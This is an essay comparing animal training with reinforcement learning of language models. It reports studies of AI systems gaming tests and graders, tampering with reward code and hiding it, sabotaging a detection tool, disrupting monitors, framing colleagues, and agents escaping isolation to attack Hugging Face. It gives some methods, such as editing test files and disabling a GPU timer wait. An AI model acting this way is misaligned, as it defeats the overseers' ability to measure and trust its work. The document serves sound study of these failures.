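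A coding agent has more options, because it can often reach the files that decide its score. ICLR Blogposts mentions a report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, edited a file of tests so that they would all pass. In 2025 Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described more elaborate cheating by OpenAI's o3. When o3 had to write a fast program, it traced through the running software to find the answer the scoring system had already calculated. It also switched off the step that makes a timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so its program appeared to take almost no time.

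o3 was taking a test, so its score did not change its weights. The tendency to cheat must have come from earlier training, or from o3 working out during the test that the scoring system was open to it. An animal trainer would recognise the faulty contingency in either case. But Kelly had only to discover that small pieces earned fish, while o3 found and changed the machinery that measured its success. Researchers call interference with the process that produces the reward "reward tampering", and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

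### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether small hacks lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, first by flattering the user's political views and later in worse ways, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, where it could change its reward.

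The model changed this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, although it had never received a reward for doing so. In seven of these trials it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The series of tasks resembles shaping because each kind of cheating prepared the model for the next, but the last step in rare cases appeared without any reward. The researchers set up the experiment to make tampering possible, telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private place to write its plans. Anthropic did not claim that its models of the time would behave this way in ordinary use.

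### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a much stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The blogger thezvi quotes the paper's main results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models.

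The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At the same point in training, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak version of a tool for detecting such behaviour. AI researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment".

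None of this other misconduct had earned a reward in the programming tasks. Animals also generalise, but between things that look or sound alike. Editing a test and sabotaging a research tool have little in common except that people disapprove of both. A language model can learn to connect them from its pretraining text, in which people who cheat in one way often do other bad things.

The researchers then tried to remove the problem. After training on human ratings of ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Using a wider variety of such training was more effective. According to thezvi, removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help, but making the hacks impossible did. When hacks worked only half the time, the effect was about half as large. An animal trainer would probably have started by removing the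 loophole, since that is the usual way to fix a faulty contingency.

### Giving permission to cheat

The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested five additions to the model's instructions. With suitable wording, the model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but its other misconduct fell almost to its original level.

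The reward was the same with and without permission, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. A common explanation is that repeatedly breaking the rules makes a model more like the rule-breakers in its pretraining text, while cheating with permission does not, because the model is only doing what it was asked to do.

Animal trainers use a similar-looking technique, in which they teach a dog to bark only after a signal and then stop giving the signal. This limits when the dog barks, but nobody would expect permission to bark to make the dog less likely to bite. Permission to cheat, however, also seemed to change the model's behaviour in situations that had nothing to do with cheating.

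But the instructions may also work partly as a signal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. If so, a model trained with permission might behave well in ordinary tests and badly when something reminds it of its training. Inoculation would then be closer to teaching a dog to bark on command, and a trainer would want to know what other cues make the dog bark.

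People who discussed the finding with thezvi disagreed about how encouraging it was. A member of OpenAI's red team, which looks for weaknesses in its models, thought it should make people more confident that developers can solve the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that developers can't simply permit cheating on tasks that matter. One reader added that hacks are by definition unintended, so preventing them will get harder once models are better programmers than the people who check them.

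### A replication outside Anthropic

Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's training tasks or the weights of its models. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models, and described it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The main reward depended on passing tests for difficult programming problems, and the researchers left three loopholes open. One let a program shut itself down with a signal for success before the tests had run.

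In one set of runs, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most of the settings tried. The reward was the same for an honest solution as for one that used a loophole.

In another set of runs, the models' only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 invented documents. Two versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo learned to cheat, but two open models from OpenAI did not. Knowing about a loophole was not enough, because no model found the hacks this way until Golechha and colleagues made the training explore more widely.

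They then gave the cheating models four kinds of test for other misconduct. The table shows the percentage of answers that another AI model classified as misaligned. Each row is a separate training run.

| Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
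| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The spread was therefore real but uneven, and most of it appeared in the test about framing a colleague. Reward was not the only cause. The invented documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this effect. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in comparison runs where cheating was impossible.

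Giving a model permission to cheat did not clearly keep it from other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the instructions, and it disrupted the monitor and framed a colleague most often under versions meant to inoculate it against this. These runs may not have been a good test, because they used a KL penalty, which seemed to reduce the spread of misconduct in other runs. Models trained with the penalty often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated without mentioning it.

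Golechha and colleagues suggest that smaller open models may associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing than Claude does, or may simply memorise the three hacks. If the association explains the spread, adding pretraining text that condemns reward hacking should increase it, which researchers could test. An animal trainer would have no reason to predict this, because a dolphin's behaviour doesn't depend on what people have written about dolphins that hoard litter.

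### Agents that tried to fool the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

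This part would not surprise an animal trainer. Pryor's first rule is to ask only for what the animal can already do at least some of the time. When an animal can't earn its food in the intended way, it tends to try other things, some of which the trainer may not want.

The agents' apparent motives are less familiar. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that in their reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. So a learner can pursue the score even when it recognises that its designer would object.

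The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had concluded from a description of the test that the scorer would check how they obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not check this, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had. Much of their work on faking evidence therefore did not help them cheat.

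This work was closer to superstition than to successful reward hacking in its effect on reward. But it came from a mistaken theory about the scorer, not from a reward that happened to follow some action. In that respect, it was more like the behavior of the people in Aeschleman's experiment, who may have believed they were keeping the word "bad" off the screen, than that of Skinner's pigeons.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Neither Kelly nor Hans did anything comparable. The agents' risk-taking is hard to explain by each agent's own reward, although some of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

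Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, under an agreement that restricted their questions and let the company redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. Given these limits, it can't establish whether past rewards had taught the agents to study their graders, or whether the agents worked this out for themselves from what they knew about tests.

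## Where training by gradients differs from training an animal

The policy gradient formula doesn't require a model to have any information about its scorer, though OpenAI's agents studied theirs. A dog can see, smell and eat the biscuit it earns. A language model's reward is a number that the training program calculates after the model has finished its answer and normally never shows to the model. The model starts its next attempt with no memory of the last one, and only a small change in its weights carries over.

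Researchers disagree about whether this makes the word "reward" misleading. The dispute matters for the comparison with animals because some of the behavior the Brelands saw seems to depend on the animal noticing its food.

### Whether a model gets its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a program trained by reward usually does not come to want reward the way a trained dog wants biscuits. He calls a program a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

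In Turner's example, a person trains an AI agent to put litter in a bin and presses a button to reward it each time. The agent's network is presumably dealing with litter at that moment, so the reward strengthens whatever made it notice the litter and pick it up. The agent may later work out what the button does, but nobody has rewarded it for seeking reward, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave the agent less interested in litter. On this view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" rather than giving it a goal.

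Training favours programs that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly, so it does not particularly favour programs that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it did not produce people who care about that above all else.

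Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume conditions no real learner meets. A program that could work out the value of every action in every situation would cross the world to take a drug if the drug was rewarding enough, but one that learns only from its own attempts will not pick up the habit if it never tries the drug.

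Thorndike's cats learned without coming to expect anything, and Turner's account is close to Thorndike's law of effect, applied to what happens inside a network. Turner's original essay described reward as strengthening whatever computation came before it, a mistake Skinner may also have made. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because policy gradients don't always work that way, as the earlier example of a useless word showed.

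The contrast between a dog, which receives a reward, and a model, which doesn't, depends partly on what one counts as the learner. When a dog eats a biscuit, the biscuit goes to its stomach, while signals from its nose and tongue cause chemical changes in its brain that alter what it does later. Those changes play much the same part as the update to a model's weights, and the brain doesn't receive the biscuit either.

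This reply seems right about how the learning happens, but it leaves out that the dog also perceives the food. The dog can smell the biscuit before it sits, notice when no biscuit comes, and remember both the next day. Because the dog experiences food as an event, other events can come to signal it. The best explanation of the pigs' rooting depends on this kind of signalling.

Some training methods also train a value network, which predicts the reward from the situation so far, and use its prediction as the baseline. The value network often shares weights with the policy, so part of the model does learn about reward directly. Its prediction resembles v in the simulated pigeon of Dayan and colleagues, which was the average reward that followed the light. But v made the pigeon more likely to take one particular action, while the value network's prediction only helps to judge how good each action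 was.

Programs that plan ahead choose the action with the best predicted result. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan this way. Animals plan at least some of the time, so the essay may describe simple training programs better than it describes animals.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A language model can also know about reward without receiving any, because it has read about rewards, tests and graders. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model may already reason about reward sometimes, and training could strengthen that reasoning as it could any other reasoning.

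In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour seldom reveals this, because when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

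The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks, because a capable model may recognise a test if its instructions say what the grader rewards. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The "grader gap" is the percentage of list comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the percentage in the second copy's. A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference, and a negative one means that it followed the users'. If reading about list comprehensions had simply made the model write more of them, both copies would have done so and the gap would have stayed near zero.

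In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. The researchers ran this test on two copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
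|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late model still mostly acted as the grader rewarded.

When the documents described two other authorities, rather than the grader, disagreeing about coding style, the gap changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the growth of the grader gap was not just the model getting better at absorbing documents. That growth also varied between tests, and the figures from before safety training do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

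Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After Redwood Research trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the model's average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A weaker reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Reward hacking and reward-seeking are still distinct, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit, without reasoning about who is checking.

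These results do not show that the late o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The tests offered no actual reward, and a model might follow the grader to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Turner did expect that intelligent agents would probably care about reward, but only as a weak, secondary interest, and the 78-point difference is larger than that would suggest.

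### Breeding instead of training

If the model doesn't get a reward, selective breeding may be a better comparison than training. A breeder could ask a hundred dogs to sit and breed only from those that do. After enough generations, the puppies would sit when asked, although no dog had ever been rewarded for it. The breeder chooses where to test the dogs, as a developer chooses the training tasks. The dogs end up suited to those conditions, so if the breeder always tests them in the same kitchen, they may not sit anywhere else.

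The arithmetic of breeding also matches policy gradients in one respect. Suppose that one dog in ten sits, that sitters leave twice as many puppies as the others, and that puppies take after their parents. In the next generation, two dogs in 11, or 18 per cent, will sit. If a model gives an answer 10 per cent of the time and an update doubles the odds of that answer, its probability also rises to 18 per cent.

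A breeder doesn't need to know why some dogs sit. The breeder keeps the ones that do and waits for new variation to arise by chance. A policy gradient program instead calculates how to change every weight in a single network. To do the same with a dog, someone would have to examine its brain while it sat and then adjust the connections responsible.

A training program therefore selects among one model's attempts, not among many models. Breeding from one litter doesn't change the dogs in another, but a model's attempts all come from the same weights, so strengthening one behaviour can change another, as happened when the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

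Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more than animal training in one respect. The Brelands taught their pigs to carry coins but left the pigs' instincts unchanged, whereas a breeder could reduce the instinct to root over many generations. Reinforcement learning can likewise change the weights that produce a model's pretrained habits, which is one more reason to doubt that those habits will return while the training continues.

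### Delay

Thorndike doubted that a cat could learn from a long-delayed reward. A model learns just as well whether the program scores its answer after a second or a day, because its weights stay the same between the answer and the score.

The simplest methods give every word of an answer the same advantage, so an action's position within an attempt often makes no difference. An animal trainer would expect useless habits to form just before the reward, like the button presses in Catania and Cutts's experiment. In a model trained by these methods, a pointless opening sentence is as likely to survive as a pointless closing one.

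A model rewarded only for its final answer needs many attempts to learn which steps helped. If a step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 60 per cent, it takes about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it before the expected difference is twice the size of a typical chance difference. A program can collect that many quickly, but a trainer with one dog would prefer to click at the right moment. The click bridges the delay before the dog's reward, whereas grading each step of a model's solution mainly reduces the number of attempts it needs.

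Developers can reintroduce the effect of delay by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 moves after an action counts for less than 1 per cent of its full value when the action is judged. Developers can choose the discount factor, but a cat's trainer has to work within the delay that the cat can handle.

### Hunger and the size of the reward

Under a KL penalty, larger rewards let a model move further from its earlier policy. An animal trainer might instead expect them to bring out the model's older habits, because the Brelands' pigs rooted more when they were hungrier.

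In some training programs, the size of the reward makes no difference. These programs calculate each answer's advantage by subtracting the batch's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If the reward is doubled to 2, the average and the standard deviation both double to 1. The advantages are still 1 and −1, and the model gets the same update.

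Hunger also wears off as an animal eats, which is one reason trainers use small pieces of food and short sessions. A model never gets full, so the developer doesn't have to stop training for that reason.

### Instincts and habits from text

Animals tend to treat a signal like the reward that follows it, so trainers who know the species and the reward can reasonably guess which instinct will interfere with training.

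They could not do the same for a language model. Its habits come from text that people wrote for many purposes, and most of those habits have no special link to reward. The rewards for a correct proof and a polite reply are both numbers, and neither is part of the model's input. The kind of reward does not make a model more likely to write Python or mention goblins, unless the scoring rule happens to favour these.

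A possible exception is behaviour that people associate with tests. Pretraining text contains a lot about exams, cheating and graders, so a prompt that looks like a test might elicit some of the behaviour described there. In an example hand-picked by Højmark and colleagues, an o3 checkpoint found a file called grader.py and added unrelated code to its program because the file checked for it. The file acted a little like the pigs' coin, as a sign that reward was near. But o3's earlier training may well have rewarded similar behaviour, whereas the Brelands never rewarded rooting.

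### When the reward stops

A pigeon trained to peck for food pecks less and less once the food stops, a process called extinction. Developers usually fix a model's weights when they release it, and a model with fixed weights does not undergo extinction, however many unrewarded answers it gives. It may behave differently towards the end of a long conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

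Stopping the reward would not cause extinction during training either, because the weights don't change when every answer earns the same reward. An animal trainer can ignore a bad habit until it fades, but the program has to give a higher reward to something else that the model sometimes does. Good habits also last without further reward, at least until somebody trains the model on something new.

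### Telling the learner what the reward is for

A trainer can't explain to a dog why it is getting a biscuit. The dog has to work out from the timing whether it earned the biscuit by sitting, looking up or keeping quiet. Developers can write an explanation in the training prompt, and some models learned something different from the same reward when developers gave them permission to cheat there. Documents can also affect a model's behaviour when no reward is involved, as they did in the promise test.

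The law of effect predicts that two learners with the same tendencies, in the same situation and given the same rewards, will learn the same thing. An animal trainer can usually rely on that, but an AI developer also has to consider how the model interprets the task and what it has read about similar tasks.

### A rat trainer's six proposals

The neuroscientist who wrote *Alignment Fine-Tuning* started from animals and worked out what AI developers should do. The resulting proposals are a fairer test of what animal training can contribute than explanations made after the event. The author had trained rats and mice for 20 years and wrote the post at Turner's suggestion. It lists six ideas for teaching models to behave well, with the author's favourite first:

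1. Train early.
2. Mark the moment when the learner goes right or wrong.
3. Let the learner redo its errors.
4. Vary the irrelevant cues.
5. Contrast similar cues that call for different responses.
6. Guard against extinction.

Shaping is not on the list because the author left out several techniques that AI researchers already seemed to use widely or that looked less promising.

### Train early

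The author says rats that have just left their mothers learn to tell arbitrary signals apart quickly and reliably, while adult rats learn slowly and unreliably. Puppies that attend "puppy kindergarten" do better in later training. The author therefore suggests rewarding a language model for good behaviour as soon as it shows any that people can recognise, and repeating this throughout training. Early lessons might then affect how the model learns everything else, and so be harder to undo.

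Reinforcement can't start at the beginning of pretraining, because the model produces gibberish then and reward can't strengthen good behaviour that never occurs. But developers can add text about good behaviour to the training data at any stage.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights each, which they trained from scratch, changing only what the text contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of millions of invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in dangerous situations. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with one good and one bad option, and asked what an AI assistant would do. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option.

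| Training text | Scenarios related to the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same training as assistants. When the instructions also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effects of earlier training can therefore last through assistant training, as the rat trainer hoped.

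The timing results are less favourable to the proposal. Tice and colleagues gave another model about a tenth as many of the good documents, all in the last 1 per cent of its training before it became an assistant. Before the assistant training, these late documents had a larger effect than documents given throughout. After it, the model given late documents chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model given them throughout.

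*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found no general advantage in introducing safety material at the start of pretraining. Models were safest in normal use when the material first appeared partway through. A delayed start could also make them more robust to harmless further training, the reverse of what the author expected. Starting early did make models easier to steer with a method that accounts for safety while generating the answer.

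The comparison with young rats may fail because a network has no childhood. The author suspects that young mammals learn well because their brains change easily while they depend on their parents. How easily a network changes depends largely on the step size, which the developer sets and can raise again later. Tice and colleagues reset the step size for the last tenth of training, which may partly explain why the documents they added then worked so well.

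Their study leaves the original proposal partly untested, because it used text where the author had suggested reward. The later training did not include reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which companies now use heavily. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers could not repeat each run because pretraining is expensive.

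### Mark the moment and redo the error

The author's rats hear a beep at the moment they do the right thing. As long as the beep is reliable, the food can become irregular and gradually rarer. The equivalent for a model is to grade each step of its reasoning, but the model may learn to write steps that score well while it goes on doing what it did before. The beep doesn't carry this risk, because a rat writes no account of its behaviour that could change while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI warned in March 2026 that training against a model's visible reasoning about its graders might only make that reasoning harder to detect.

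When a rat picks the wrong door, the author shows it which door had the treat behind it and immediately repeats the trial. A model could similarly retry from the point where its reasoning first went wrong. The author expects this to change mainly the weights responsible for the error.

The policy gradient formula supports that expectation. Suppose two attempts share their first 20 steps, then one reaches the right answer and earns 1 while the other earns 0. The average is 0.5, so the shared steps get an advantage of 0.5 from one attempt and −0.5 from the other, and these cancel. Only the steps after the split change in probability. If the two attempts had been separate from the start, the program would also have rewarded and penalised chance differences between their openings.

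The difficulty is finding the right place to split, because measuring each step as Du and colleagues do would take a lot of computation during training.

The author also suggests choosing a better answer from the model's own likely alternatives. Developers already do something similar when they train on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 such pairs in their assistant training but did not test whether the pairs worked better than scoring each answer separately.

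### Vary the cues

A dog that learns to sit at a class in the park may not sit at home, because it can't tell whether the word, the park or the cookie in the trainer's hand was what mattered. So trainers vary the place, the person and the distractions, and sometimes leave out the reward. The author recommends doing the same with models. Varied training helped in Anthropic's work on cheating.

The presence of a grader, however, is a cue that is very hard to vary, because training by reward always involves one. A model can therefore learn to do whatever the grader seems likely to reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more situations may not remove this tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will earn full reward in every situation, leaving nothing for training to correct.

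Dogs can pose a similar problem by behaving well only when somebody is watching. A trainer can hide and step in when the dog misbehaves, which can work because a dog, unlike a language model, can't read about hidden trainers. OpenAI's study of o3 found that reasoning about oversight and reward became more common during reinforcement learning, and that later training to behave well did not eliminate it.

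### Contrast the cues

Animals can also learn too broadly. A bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly may stop eating insects altogether. To prevent this, a trainer presents two similar cues in the same session and rewards a different response to each. The author warns that this has to happen before the first response becomes too strong, or the animal will never produce the other one for the trainer to reward. A model also has to learn the two responses before the first becomes too strong, because training can't reward a response the model never produces.

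The author considers the application to AI self-evident and says no more about it. Tice and colleagues' work offers some indirect support. Many of their documents about good behaviour show an AI system considering the wrong action and rejecting it. The model trained on them did much better than the one whose training data contained almost nothing about AI, which suggests that seeing both options helps. But the first model also saw many more examples of good behaviour, so a proper test would compare these documents with ones that describe only the right action.

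Emergent misalignment, the spread from cheating to other misconduct, is the most worrying case of learning too broadly. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not protect models against it.

### Guard against extinction

The author's last proposal grew out of a mistaken assumption in the first version of the post, that released models keep changing their weights in response to each user's feedback. After readers pointed out that this is not common, the author corrected the text throughout and moved the ideas that depended on that assumption to the end of the list.

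Dogs can lose their training in different ways. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule. That can't happen to a model with fixed weights. Another dog has learned not to steal from the table, but it gets the Thanksgiving turkey while nobody is home, and that single large reward undoes years of training. Further training could similarly undo what a model had learned by rewarding the opposite behavior.

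There is some evidence on how well good behaviour survives further training. The effect of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted when the researchers trained their models on harmless new material. But the model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI became slightly worse during its training as an assistant, even though that training included safety examples. The researchers attribute this to the examples, which dealt mostly with harmful requests from users and hardly at all with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Similarly, practising "sit" with a dog does little to maintain "stay".

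If companies start to let released models learn from their users, the author's original worry will apply. The post suggests then splitting each adjustable weight into three parts. The first would stay fixed at its value on release, the second would learn quickly from the user but soon fade back to zero, and the third would learn and fade slowly. The author compares the quick part to a dog that finds it can get away with stealing food at today's barbecue but still doesn't steal from the dining table.
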